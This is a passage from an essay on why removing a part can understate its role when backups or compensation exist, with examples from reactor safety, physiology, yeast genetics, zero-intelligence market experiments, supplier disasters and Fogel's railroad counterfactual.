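Sagan's argument is strongest against adding backups of the same kind, because backups that work in different ways have fewer weaknesses in common. If using a different design for one of two thermostats cuts the failures they share from 10% to 1% of each one's failures, the chance that both fail drops from 0.00108 to about 0.0002. Diversity also helped at Forsmark, where hydraulic pressure pushed the control rods into the core and stopped the chain reaction even though half of the electric motors that also insert them had no power. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2009 report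 recommended that plants with only electric cooling systems consider a different source of power, such as a diesel-driven pump or a fast-starting gas turbine.

Regular tests can reveal shared faults before an emergency does, and a manager can plant known faults to check whether each inspector is still looking. But neither diversity nor testing addresses overcompensation, since a backup that passes its tests gives people even more reason to rely on it.

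### Backups that fail unnoticed

A standby backup needs testing because its failure has no visible effect. As long as the first thermostat works, the room is equally warm whether or not the standby is broken.

Suppose a standby thermostat has a 1% chance of breaking each month. If the owner tests it every month and repairs any fault at once, it is out of order about 0.5% of the time. With a yearly test, this rises to about 6%. If the owner never tests it, it has a 70% chance of being broken after ten years, and the owner may still believe that the room has a backup.

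The first thermostat can also fail unnoticed. If the standby takes over smoothly, the room stays warm and the owner may not realize that only one working thermostat is left. An alarm on each device would reveal the failure, unlike a thermometer in the room.

Testing a backup is useful only if the test resembles the emergency. After the Forsmark event, the supplier of the battery-backed units found that the units' protection worked as expected between 85% and 110% of normal voltage. A routine test within that range would have revealed no fault, but the surge went well beyond it.

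Wishart and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which maintenance workers fail to seal a pump's control cabinet. The pump runs normally until a steam leak makes the room humid, and then it fails. A test on a dry day would not reveal the problem. More frequent maintenance wouldn't fully solve this, since maintenance left the cabinet unsealed in this example and caused the short circuit at Forsmark.

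## Organisms: what removal shows over time and across conditions

Nobody has a wiring diagram for an animal like the one engineers have for a reactor, so biologists often remove a nerve, a group of cells or a gene to find out what it does. In many cases the organism carries on much as before. But they can find a large effect from removing the same part if they measure a different quantity, remove it at a different age or change the conditions.

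### The average and the spread

Nerve endings in the walls of the aorta and the carotid arteries of the neck sense blood pressure. When pressure rises, they trigger a reflex that slows the heart and relaxes the blood vessels, and when pressure falls, the reflex does the opposite. This *baroreceptor reflex* is a clear example of a controller.

In 1973 Cowley, Liard and Guyton cut these nerves in dogs and recorded their blood pressure around the clock. The review *Neurocardiology* quotes their conclusion that the reflex's main function is "not to set the chronic level of arterial blood pressure" but to keep variations in pressure small.

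Norman and colleagues (1981) measured this contrast in rats. They compared nine rats whose nerves they had cut a month earlier with eight intact ones, recording blood pressure continuously for 24 hours through a tube in the aorta. They also took readings while each rat rested in a restrainer. The figures are in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg).

| | Nerves cut | Nerves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 24 hours | 119 | 119 |
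| Standard deviation over 24 hours | 19 | 8 |
| Average in the restrainer | 145 | 119 |

Cutting the nerves left the rats' average daily blood pressure unchanged but more than doubled its spread. If the readings follow a bell curve, an intact rat spends about 18 minutes a day more than 20 mm Hg away from its average, and a rat without the reflex spends about seven hours. These highs and lows cancel out in the daily average. A removal test therefore gives the reflex a score of zero if the target is the right average over a day, and a high score if the target is the right pressure at every moment.

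(The zero is also approximate. With so few rats, a true difference of up to about 12 mm Hg in either direction would fit the data.)

Norman and colleagues warned that the readings in the restrainer gave a false impression of high blood pressure. The readings do misrepresent a rat's everyday pressure, but they are informative about the reflex because restraint is a disturbance. It raised the pressure by 26 mm Hg in rats without the reflex and had no visible effect on the others.

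Something else must hold average blood pressure in place. Pressure rises to dangerous levels right after the operation, then falls most of the way back within about a day. Other receptors, in the heart and lungs, may take over part of the job. The kidneys may also contribute, since they can lower blood pressure over a longer period by getting rid of salt and water.

*Neural set point for the control of arterial pressure* reports that some researchers originally took the unchanged average as evidence that no part of the nervous system helps regulate pressure. That doesn't follow, because the operation cuts only one set of sensors, and the brain still has nerves running to the kidneys.

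Even the finding that average pressure stays the same is disputed. *Neurocardiology* describes work from the 1980s in which Krieger and colleagues cut the same nerves in rats and found a lasting rise in average pressure. It adds that any result is hard to interpret, because cutting the nerves deprives the brain of a major input and the brain may rewire itself in response.

Thrasher tried to avoid this problem in dogs by making a pressure sensor read too low instead of disconnecting it. He left one carotid nerve intact, cut the others, and restricted blood flow to the remaining sensor, so that it sensed a lower pressure than the rest of the body had. The dogs' blood pressure rose by 22 mm Hg. The review calls this "chronic" hypertension, and the quotation marks are the review's own.

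This shows that the reflex can move the average, but not that it normally sets that average. A heater stuck on full would overheat a room even if the room had a working second thermostat. *Patterns of cardiovascular variability after long-term sino-aortic denervation in unanesthetized adult rats* describes the long-term effect as still unclear, partly because many earlier experiments were short or did not check that the nerves had stayed disconnected.

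### The same neurons at birth and in adulthood

The rats had a month to adjust before anyone measured them. *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice* (Luquet, Perez and colleagues, 2005) shows most clearly how much difference such a delay can make. It examines a group of neurons at the base of the brain that release NPY and AgRP, two substances that stimulate appetite. Injecting either one into a rodent's brain makes the animal eat a lot. Yet mice born without the genes for them eat almost normally, so it was unclear whether the neurons mattered.

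The researchers bred mice that carried the human receptor for diphtheria toxin in these neurons. They could then kill only these neurons, at a time they chose, by giving the mice a dose of the toxin that ordinary mice tolerate.

When the mice got the toxin at one day old, the number of these neurons per brain slice fell from 78 to about 10. The mice grew up weighing about 11% less than their littermates but ate as much as them at nine weeks, even after a 12-hour fast.

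When adult mice got the same dose, their food intake fell below 20% of normal a week after a single injection, or within five days if they had two. By then they had lost a fifth of their body weight, and the researchers had to put them down. The mice drank more water than before, which showed that they could still reach the feeding tubes and lick. Liquid food delivered straight to the stomach could keep them alive.

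| What the mice lost | When | Effect on feeding |
|---|---|---|
| The gene for NPY or AgRP | From conception | Little |
| Most of the neurons | First days of life | Little |
| Most of the neurons | Adulthood | Starvation within about a week |

Luquet and colleagues infer that feeding starts to depend on these neurons at some point between 8 and 45 days after birth. A mouse that loses them earlier has time to develop another way of regulating its appetite, but an adult starves within a few days.

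Ten of 15 mice survived a second dose in adulthood, so most of them no longer needed the neurons. The second dose tested a simpler explanation, that the few neurons left after the first injection were working harder. If they were, the second dose should have killed the mice. In the five that died, those neurons may well have been doing the job all along.

The experiment didn't show what takes over in the newborns, and one explanation for why the adults starve has not held up. Luquet and colleagues suggested that the neurons normally restrain a pathway that suppresses appetite, and that without them this pathway became overactive. *Starvation after AgRP neuron ablation is independent of melanocortin signaling* (2008) tested this in mice in which that pathway was already blocked, and concluded that it wasn't the cause.

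Unlike a standby thermostat, which exists while the first one is working, the replacement in these mice apparently develops *because* the neurons are missing, so a normal adult has no backup for them. Comparing mice that grew up with and without the neurons would give the neurons a score close to zero, even though a normal adult can't survive without them for more than a week or so.

Removing the neurons in adulthood is clearly the better test of what they do in a normal adult. Gropp, Shanabrough and colleagues (2005), in *Agouti-related peptide-expressing neurons are mandatory for feeding*, also found that destroying them in adult mice sharply reduced feeding.

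Deaths after sudden removal can be hard to interpret, though. Some control mice also died after the toxin was injected into the abdomen, probably because it was harming them in some other way, and injections into muscle gave more reliable results. *Role of Agouti-Related Protein-Expressing Neurons in Lactation* reports that females that had lost these neurons as newborns could still become pregnant, give birth and nurse their young, even though nursing makes a mouse eat much more. So starvation in adults doesn't show that mice can't regulate their appetite without these neurons.

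### Yeast in more than a thousand conditions

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and biologists keep collections of strains that each lack one of them. According to Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008), in *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, about 80% of the genes can each be deleted with no obvious effect in rich medium, a broth that supplies most of what the cells need.

The researchers then ran 1,144 tests on these collections, exposing the cells to various chemicals or other stresses, and measured how well each strain grew. This time, 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition.

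Deleting a gene can be harmless in rich medium either because another gene does the same job or because the job doesn't need doing there. For example, a cell doesn't need a gene for making a nutrient that the medium already supplies. Changing the conditions can reveal what such a gene is for, but it reveals nothing about a gene with a backup unless the backup fails under the new conditions.

The exact 97% figure depends heavily on how strict the threshold was, because a "measurable" effect can be small, and chance alone can produce one somewhere in over a thousand tests. If each test wrongly flagged a harmless deletion one time in 1,000, a strain with such a deletion would have a 68% chance of at least one false flag across all 1,144 tests. Still, the gap between 80% harmless in one medium and 3% harmless in every condition is very large.

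*Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* points out that some deletions with no effect on growth still change the cell's metabolism. Measuring growth alone would miss these changes.

### Deleting two genes at once

To find genes that cover for each other, one can delete them in pairs. The usual way to score a pair is to compare the growth of the double mutant with the product of the two single mutants' growth, where 1 is normal:

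$$\text{interaction} = f_{AB} - f_A \times f_B.$$

If one deletion slows growth to 0.9 of the normal rate and another slows it to 0.8, we expect the double mutant to grow at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if the two don't interact. If each deletion alone is harmless but the two together are lethal, the score is 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. Geneticists call such a pair *synthetic lethal*. Deleting both genes is the cellular equivalent of removing both thermostats.

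Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues, in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, built more than 23 million double mutants, covering about 90% of yeast's genes. About 550,000 of the double mutants (roughly 2.4%) did worse than expected, which is called a negative interaction, and about 350,000 did better, which is called a positive interaction.

Only some of these pairs are backups. Genes that yeast can't live without had five times as many interactions as the others, but they can't have full backups, or yeast could live without them. The researchers weakened these genes because deleting them would have killed the cells. Two weakened parts of the same process can also make each other's damage worse. The best evidence of a backup is an interacting pair in which deleting either gene alone has no effect.

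If any one of three genes can perform a function, removing genes two at a time won't reveal it, as in the building with three hidden controllers. Testing every triple of yeast's 6,000 genes would mean testing about 36 billion combinations.

### How a partner gene responds

Many backup pairs began when an ancestor's DNA was copied twice. *Genetic Redundancy* (Kafri, Springer and Pilpel, 2009) describes a circuit in which one duplicate, α, holds down the activity of the other, β. Both make proteins that do the same job. When α's level drops, β's rises, and their total stays roughly steady.

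Suppose the cell needs 100 units of protein and β makes up 80% of whatever α leaves missing.

| | α makes | β makes | Total | Total if β stayed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 90 | 8 | 98 | 98 |
| α runs low | 70 | 24 | 94 | 78 |
| α deleted | 0 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| β deleted | 90 | 0 | 90 | – |

The cell loses only 18 units when α is deleted, although α was making 90, and it loses 8 when β is deleted. But β responds to shortages, while α in this example does not, so the gene whose removal has the larger effect is not the one doing the controlling.

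Kafri and colleagues suggest that circuits like this may exist to smooth out everyday fluctuations, and that covering for a lost gene may be a side effect. If so, β makes small corrections all the time rather than sitting idle as a spare, and the loss of α is just the largest shortage it corrects.

Real examples are messier. *Expression Dynamics and Genetic Compensation of Cell Cycle Paralogues in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* found that the share of yeast cells with no detectable messenger RNA from the gene *CLB1* drops from 68% to 27% when its partner, *CLB2*, is missing. Two genes that direct muscle development, *MyoD* and *Myf5*, work in separate groups of cells. If *MyoD* is faulty, the cells that use *Myf5* multiply, so a population of cells compensates.

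Compensation is often partial. *MBNL proteins in health, disease, and therapeutic applications* describes mice that lack MBNL1, a protein that helps to edit genetic messages. A related protein, MBNL2, becomes more abundant and maintains some of the editing, but many messages that depend on MBNL1 are still edited incorrectly. Mice that also lack one copy of the *Mbnl2* gene are much sicker.

This kind of response occurred in a minority of the gene pairs tested in two studies. Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss in cancer*, cite a yeast study of 202 duplicate pairs. Just over 10% responded to a deletion by making more of the partner protein, and only in conditions where the cell needed the lost function. In human cells, Venkatesh and colleagues first knocked out genes for which they expected compensation,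 and the partner protein rose in 14 of the 46 pairs they could test.

They then looked at 930 tumours, many of which had lost one copy of various genes. In 5,128 comparisons, losing a copy was associated with more of a related protein 12% of the time and less of it 10%. These are correlations in tumours that survived the loss, so they don't prove that the loss caused the change. A related protein can also compensate for a lost gene without becoming more active, if there was already enough of it.

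The falls in protein are also a problem for the removal test. Some related proteins join together and may keep each other stable, so removing one can also reduce the amount of the other. The test then measures the combined effect of both losses and overstates what the first protein does.

### When the method of removal triggers the backup

One kind of compensation depends on how the experimenter breaks the gene. In zebrafish, blocking production of one protein did more damage than a mutation that ruined its gene. Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, recount how later work explained such differences. Some mutations make the cell produce a faulty message, which the cell detects and destroys. Destroying the message can then increase the activity of genes with a similar sequence, which may be able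 to do the same job.

The trigger is therefore the destroyed message, not the missing protein. If experimenters delete the whole gene, or the stretch of DNA that switches it on, there is no faulty message to destroy. *Expanding the CRISPR/Cas toolkit* recommends these methods to avoid this kind of rescue. So two experiments that both "remove the gene" can give different results.

Biologists have found this response in zebrafish, mice, worms and human cells, but only for some genes. Marszałek and colleagues looked for it in 282 wild strains of yeast, which together carried 2,863 gene copies with mutations that cut the protein short. The cells destroyed many of the faulty messenger RNAs, but they showed no clear sign of compensating by using the healthy copy or related genes more.

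The study could have missed rarer cases because it covered only the 2,697 genes active enough to measure well. Each strain still had a healthy copy of the damaged gene, and Marszałek and colleagues suspect that the damage was too mild for compensation to evolve.

Half a gene's normal output can be nearly enough. Suppose the speed of a chemical pathway is proportional to $E/(E + 0.1)$, where $E$ is the amount of one enzyme and 1 is normal. Halving the enzyme lowers the speed from 0.91 to 0.83, a loss of about 8%. The loss is small even if nothing else in the cell responds, because the pathway had plenty of enzyme to begin with.

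### Identical spares and different parts

Most of these cases involve parts that differ in structure, unlike two identical thermostats. In 2001, the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally proposed distinguishing *redundancy*, where identical parts do the same job, from *degeneracy*, where parts with different structures can do the same job. Degenerate parts may do different jobs at other times or in other conditions. For example, a radiator and an open fire can both heat a room, but only the fire works in a power cut.

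The Weizmann Institute's *Backups for the Gene Team* (2005) describes an early yeast study by Kafri, Pilpel and a colleague in similar terms. It compares the genes that fill in for a damaged one to basketball or rugby players who can manage a game of football, rather than to reserves on the bench.

Deleting genes across many environments can help distinguish identical backups from those that only partly overlap. Suppose one enzyme works in environments 1 to 70 and another in environments 31 to 100. Deleting either is harmless in the 40 environments where both work and harmful in the 30 where only the deleted one worked. If the enzymes were identical and either could make enough product alone, deleting one would be harmless everywhere. Few yeast deletions were harmless in every test, which suggests that most yeast genes don't have an identical spare that can fully replace them.

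Evolution gives another reason to expect this. A spare gene that never did anything would accumulate disabling mutations, since losing it would not harm the organism. Yet Kafri and colleagues cite duplicate genes that have kept their overlapping functions for 80 to 100 million years. They describe models by Nowak and others in which such a pair can last, for example because each gene also has its own function, or because one fails often enough for the other to be useful. They also suggest that the overlap itself may be an advantage, as in the circuit that smooths out fluctuations.

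The psychologist Karl Lashley found that destroying tissue in many parts of a rat's cortex did not disrupt its functions, and concluded that all neurons were equivalent. *Degeneracy and natural selection*, a page of notes to the book *How Emotions Are Made*, argues that he was seeing degeneracy. Different circuits could produce the same behaviour, so the rat could lose one circuit and keep the behaviour even if its neurons were not interchangeable.

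### What a harmless knockout shows

A *knockout* is an organism that lacks a working copy of a particular gene. A knockout may look healthy because the gene did nothing important, or because the organism reorganized itself to manage without it. Philosophers of biology have disagreed about how to interpret such cases.

In *Exporting Causal Knowledge in Evolutionary and Developmental Biology* (2008), Sandra Mitchell argued that such cases are awkward for James Woodward's account of causal experiments, which is a standard one. It works best when we can change one part without changing the relationships among the others. If the rest of the network reorganizes when a gene is missing, the experiment compares two systems that work differently, and we learn little from the healthy knockout about what the gene does in a normal animal.

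Anders Strand and Gry Oftedal took the missing dependence more at face value in *Functional Stability and Systems Level Causation*, published in 2009. If a function survives the loss of a gene, it doesn't depend on that gene. They argue that it depends on something at a higher level, which the system keeps even when a particular part is gone. (This has much in common with Flint's decision to speak of optimizing systems and not of optimizers.)

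Their description seems right for a synthetic lethal pair in yeast, since the cell needs at least one of the two genes to survive. But it doesn't identify which gene was performing the function at a particular time. Mitchell's point is stronger for the mice. A normal adult can't do without the neurons that regulate its appetite, and the mice that manage without them have developed differently.

A biologist convinced that a gene matters can always attribute a healthy knockout to a backup that nobody has found yet, so a claim of reorganization needs its own evidence. The experiments on mice and yeast show where to look for it. If an organism reorganizes, something in it should change after the removal. A removal too sudden for the organism to adjust to should do more harm than one early in life, and removing the suspected replacement as well should bring the harm back.

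The timing evidence supports a backup for the feeding neurons, but nobody in the 2005 study could remove the replacement because they didn't know what it was. The evidence is stronger for the MBNL proteins, because the second protein increases when the first is missing and the mice get much sicker when they lose some of the second too. The search for a response to the faulty genes in wild yeast found nothing clear, and the better explanation may be that losing one copy of those genes never did much harm.

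## Markets: when another firm would fill the role

A gene that covers for another benefits the organism they share, whereas rivals that take over a closed bakery's customers do so for their own benefit. The town can still buy cakes, but nobody makes up the closed bakery's lost income.

The removal test therefore gives opposite results for the town and for the firm. Suppose five bakeries each sell 20 cakes a day at 20 dollars a cake, of which 5 dollars is the baker's pay, and any one of them could bake for the whole town. If one closes, the town still gets 100 cakes a day at the same price. Removing that bakery has no effect if the target is the supply of cakes, but it has a large effect if the target is the bakery's own income, because the baker's pay falls from 100 dollars a day to nothing.

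The bakery pursues only one of these two targets, its own income. An owner whose income falls will change the prices or the recipes, much as a thermostat turns up the heat, but may not know how many cakes the town needs. The bakery scores zero for the town's supply, but it never pursued that target, just as Filan's liver never pursued the bank balance for which it scored high. This makes firms a weaker counterexample to the removal test than thermostats, because a thermostat with a perfect backup scores zero for the target it does pursue.

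### What everyone else loses

In a perfectly competitive market, the others lose nothing when one participant leaves. This is the *no-surplus condition*, which Ostroy (1980), in *The No-Surplus Condition as a Characterization of Perfectly Competitive Equilibrium*, used to characterize perfect competition. Let $V$ be the total gain that a group can make by trading, which is what the goods are worth to the buyers minus what they cost to make. Then for every participant $i$,

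$$V(\text{everyone}) - V(\text{everyone except } i) = \text{what } i \text{ gains}.$$

The left side is the result of a removal test. If $i$ was receiving exactly that amount, $i$ bears the whole loss. So a participant can add a great deal and still meet the condition, as long as they receive everything they add.

Suppose each of the town's 100 buyers would pay up to 50 dollars for a cake. If five bakeries each have costs of 20 dollars a cake, competition keeps the price at 20, and the buyers gain a total of 3,000 dollars a day. (The costs include the baker's pay, assuming the baker could earn as much elsewhere.) If one bakery leaves, the buyers still gain 3,000 dollars a day.

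Now suppose one bakery buys an oven that cuts its costs to 12 dollars a cake. How much buyers lose if it leaves depends on the price it was charging. If it charged just under 20 dollars, the next seller's cost, the price hardly changes. If it charged 16, perhaps to discourage its rivals from buying the same oven, the price rises to 20. If two bakeries have the oven, they compete the price down to 12, but when one leaves, the other can raise it to just under 20.

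| Which bakery leaves (amounts in dollars a day) | Buyers lose | That bakery loses | Rivals gain | Total falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five with equal costs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The only low-cost bakery, charging 20 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| The only low-cost bakery, charging 16 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 800 |
| One of two low-cost bakeries, charging 12 | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |

The low-cost bakery that charges 20 dollars meets the no-surplus condition, because it adds 800 dollars and keeps all 800. The market still isn't perfectly competitive, because the bakery would lose 8 dollars of profit for each buyer who left. At a price of 16 dollars, half of the 800 dollars goes to the buyers, so they would lose 400 dollars if the bakery left.

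A firm can be completely replaceable as a producer and still keep the price low. The two low-cost bakeries, the closest match to the two thermostats, are an example. Either can do all the baking, and losing one doesn't change the total gain. But buyers lose 800 dollars a day when one leaves, because the other bakes the same cakes and charges more for them.

### Markets with random traders

If no firm aims at the market's overall result, that result may not depend on clever traders at all. Gode and Sunder (1993) tested this by replacing the traders with programs that named prices at random. They used a *double auction*, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer.

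Gode and Sunder compared markets of graduate business students with markets of programs they called *zero-intelligence* traders, as Ladley recounts in a review of this research. Each market had six buyers and six sellers. Every buyer had a value for each unit, and every seller had a cost. Some programs could name prices that would lose them money. Others had a budget limit, so a buyer never bid more than its value and a seller never asked for less than its cost.

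The measure of success was *allocative efficiency*, the traders' combined gains as a share of the largest possible gains. Random bidding within the budget limit was enough to bring this close to 100%.

In a small example, one buyer values an item at $100, and two sellers have costs of $20 and $80. In each round, all three name random prices up to $100, and the buyer trades with the seller who made the lower offer if the bid covers it. Otherwise, they all name new prices. A sale creates a gain of $80 if the first seller makes it, but only $20 if the second does.

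Without a budget limit, each seller is equally likely to make the sale, and average efficiency is 62.5%. With the limit, the second seller can't ask for less than 80, so the first usually undercuts it. The first seller makes the sale 96% of the time, and average efficiency rises to 97%, although none of the three traders plans or learns.

Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. In *Importance of Being Intelligent* (2022), Sunder still attributed efficiency to the rules and structure of markets and social institutions.

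Random action was a poor substitute for an absent thermostat, but it suits this experiment, which tests whether the traders' intelligence matters rather than their presence. The result shows that a market can do without clever traders, but cleverness may still contribute where traders have it, just as a thermostat can heat a room even when a standby could replace it. Cleverness also helps traders reach their own targets. In the example, a patient buyer who never bids more than 30 dollars will eventually get the item for 30 or less, whereas a random buyer may pay nearly 100. The total gain is 80 dollars whenever the first seller makes the sale, but the patient buyer gets most of it.

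Later work found that the result depends on details of the market's rules. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced the original results and traced them to a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* examined one such assumption, that every trade cancels the remaining bids and offers. This rule made the programs in the 1993 markets keep drawing new prices. Without the repeated draws, the budget limit was no longer enough to make the market efficient.

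Giving the buyer and the two sellers only one draw each is a cruder change to the example, but it has a similar effect. They fail to trade 59% of the time, and average efficiency falls from 97% to 40%.

Learning improved efficiency sharply when traders got no fresh draws, but with fresh draws, traders that learned made the market slightly less efficient than random ones did. Repeated chances to trade therefore act as a backup for intelligence, and someone who tests intelligence only in a market with that backup will wrongly conclude that it hardly matters. The double auction was more efficient than the other one-trade-at-a-time rules in the comparison, with or without fresh draws, which supports Gode and Sunder's view that structure is important.

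### When disaster strikes a supplier

It is hard to check whether another firm would step in, because firms seldom close at random. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, used natural disasters to get around this. They followed the customers of companies headquartered in counties hit by 41 disasters in the United States, each of which did more than a billion dollars of damage. They left out customers based within 300 miles of the supplier to avoid cases where one disaster struck both firms.

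The suppliers' sales growth fell by about 3 to 5 percentage points for three quarters after a disaster. Their customers' sales growth then fell by 2 to 3 points, from an average of about 10%. This is a large effect given that these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. The effect on customers appeared only while the two firms were doing business, which suggests that the disaster wasn't simply hurting demand for both.

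Barrot and Sauvagnat then separated suppliers of standard inputs from suppliers of specialized ones in three ways. The table shows the fall in customers' sales growth, in percentage points, after allowing for the customers' size, age and profitability.

| What counts as a specialized supplier | Standard supplier hit | Specialized supplier hit |
|---|---|---|
| Its industry makes goods that differ from firm to firm | 0.2 | 4.3 |
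| It spends a lot on research | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| It holds many patents | 1.6 | 3.4 |

On every measure of specialization, the fall is statistically distinguishable from zero only for specialized suppliers. The contrast is clearest for the type of goods. For research and patents, the gap between the two columns could be due to chance, judging by the margins of error. Even the figure of 0.2 is compatible with a loss of about 2 points. So the study supports the claim that customers can replace a standard supplier fairly well, and gives strong evidence that they can't quickly replace a specialized one.

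The customers' losses more likely arose because switching to another supplier is slow or expensive than because the disasters also struck the alternative suppliers, as a power surge might disable both thermostats. The losses were no greater when a disaster affected a larger share of the supplier's industry.

The customers' sales also didn't rise above normal later, so they had lost these sales rather than postponed them. Their share prices fell by about 1%. Their own buyers may have gone to a competitor and still got what they wanted. Whether the supplier was replaceable therefore depends, as before, on whether we measure the customers' target or their buyers' target.

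A disaster also removes a firm only partly and temporarily. A customer that expects its supplier to reopen in a few months may wait rather than pay to redesign its product around another firm's part. If the supplier had closed for good, the customer might have lost more at first but would have had a better reason to find a replacement.

### The United States without railroads

Before the 1960s, most economic historians thought that railroads had been indispensable to American growth in the nineteenth century. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel calculated how much the country would have lost in 1890 if it had had to rely on boats and wagons instead.

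In a review essay, Davis describes how Fogel estimated what would have been lost without railroads. For long-distance trade in wheat, corn, beef and pork, Fogel compared the cost of carrying the goods by rail and by water. The cost by water included lost cargoes, slower journeys and winters when the canals froze. The railroads' advantage came to 0.6% of national output. For local transport, Fogel mainly estimated the value of farmland that would have been too far from water to use, and put the loss at about 2.1% of national output. More canals and better roads would have cut that to about 1%.

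The long-distance and local figures without the extra canals and roads add up to 2.7%, which later economists quote as Fogel's estimate. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux* gives his upper limit for the railroads' whole contribution as 5%. According to Davis, Fogel concluded that without railroads the country would have reached its income per head of 1 January 1890 by 31 March. (Three months seems too short. If income per head grows by 2% a year, it takes more than a year to make up 2.7%.)

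Fogel accepted that the railroads carried the freight. His preliminary article, *Railroads in American Economic Growth*, calls their victory over canals and rivers "decisive" and notes that one waterway after another fell out of use. By carrying the freight, the railroads kept boats from carrying it, which is preemption on a national scale.

Fogel mostly asked what it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places by other means. This seems to overestimate the loss, because people would have moved or grown something else if that was cheaper than paying the extra cost to carry on as before.

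Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) allowed for changes in trade and population across the whole country. They estimated that removing the railroads would have cut the value of farmland by 60%, and that new canals or better country roads could have prevented little of this loss. It amounts to only 3.2% of national output a year, which is closer to Fogel's result than the 60% suggests.

The much larger estimate comes from *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024). Both earlier calculations assumed that the last dollar a business spends on materials, labour or equipment produces exactly a dollar's worth of goods. Hornbeck and Rotemberg dropped this assumption. In census data on manufacturing, the last dollar typically produced more, which means businesses were too small, perhaps because they couldn't borrow enough or because they kept prices high.

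Suppose a mill's last 100 dollars of inputs produce flour worth 115. If the mill shrinks because it loses its rail link, the country saves 100 dollars of inputs but loses 115 dollars of flour. The extra cost of transport doesn't include this net loss of 15 dollars, so Fogel's method no longer gives an upper limit.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg tried several assumptions about how many people would have lived in the United States, because how much the economy would have shrunk depends on that number. *Productivity* here means the value of what the country produces minus the cost of the inputs.

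| Population in 1890 without railroads | Fall in national productivity | Fall in workers' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 32.7% |
| 33% lower | 14% | 22% |
| 51% lower | 20% | 13% |
| 66% lower | 26.7% | None |

These losses come on top of Fogel's 2.7%, so even with an unchanged population the total is about 8%, three times Fogel's figure.

The two loss columns move in opposite directions. If the country's population is held fixed, workers crowd into the places with good waterways, and their living standards fall by a third. If people can go to other countries until those who remain are as well off as they were with railroads, workers lose nothing (by assumption), and national productivity falls by more than a quarter. Someone could therefore make the railroads seem to matter enormously or hardly at all by choosing the target and the population assumption.

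The estimates also depend on the gap between what inputs cost and what they produce. If there were no gap anywhere, every figure in the productivity column would be zero. If the gap existed only in manufacturing and not in farming, the largest figure would fall from 26.7% to 16.5%. Hornbeck and Rotemberg give a range of 24.7% to 26.9% for the 26.7% figure, but that range covers only uncertainty in measuring the gaps, which affects the estimate far less than the choice of what else is allowed to change.

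By this account, extra canals would have been a poor backup for the railroads. Without railroads but with the canals Fogel proposed, productivity would still have been 23.5% lower, so the canals would have prevented only 12% of the loss. If the railroads had stayed but charged twice as much, productivity would have been 8.7% lower.

The railroads are also far from meeting the no-surplus condition. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that railroad owners received only 7% of the yearly return that society got from the railroads. Almost all of the loss from removing the railroads would therefore have fallen on people other than the owners, whereas when one of five equal bakeries closes, any lost income is the baker's own.

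### Why a rival isn't a spare

An engineer can give a backup thermostat the same target as the first and test whether it works, but nobody has set such a target for a firm's rivals or tested them as backups. If the firm closes, they will replace its output if doing so is profitable, and at a price that suits them, as the surviving low-cost bakery did.

Replacement firms also need time to take over. In the disaster study, customers lost the most sales growth three or four quarters after the event, while a good standby heater starts within minutes. The replacement may also do the job differently. A canal boat can carry the same wheat as a train, but not when the canal freezes in winter.

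A successful firm can even weaken its backups. As freight moved to the railroads, waterways fell out of use, so a country that suddenly lost its railroads in 1890 might have been worse off for some years than one that had never built them. The mice that lost their feeding neurons as adults had the same problem. Most counterfactuals about firms and technologies describe a world that never had them, where the alternatives had decades to develop.

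Disrupting one supplier sometimes hurts the customer's other suppliers too. In the disaster study, their sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points on average, though the disaster hadn't hit them directly. This makes sense if the suppliers' products are used together, since a factory that can't get gearboxes needs fewer engines.

Direct competitors can depend on each other in a similar way, because they often share suppliers. Barrot and Sauvagnat quote Alan Mulally, the head of Ford, who testified to a US Senate committee in December 2008, when other American car makers were close to collapse. Mulally warned that because 80% of their supplier networks overlapped, the failure of one or both of Ford's domestic competitors would threaten Ford too, even though Ford might have expected to pick up their customers.
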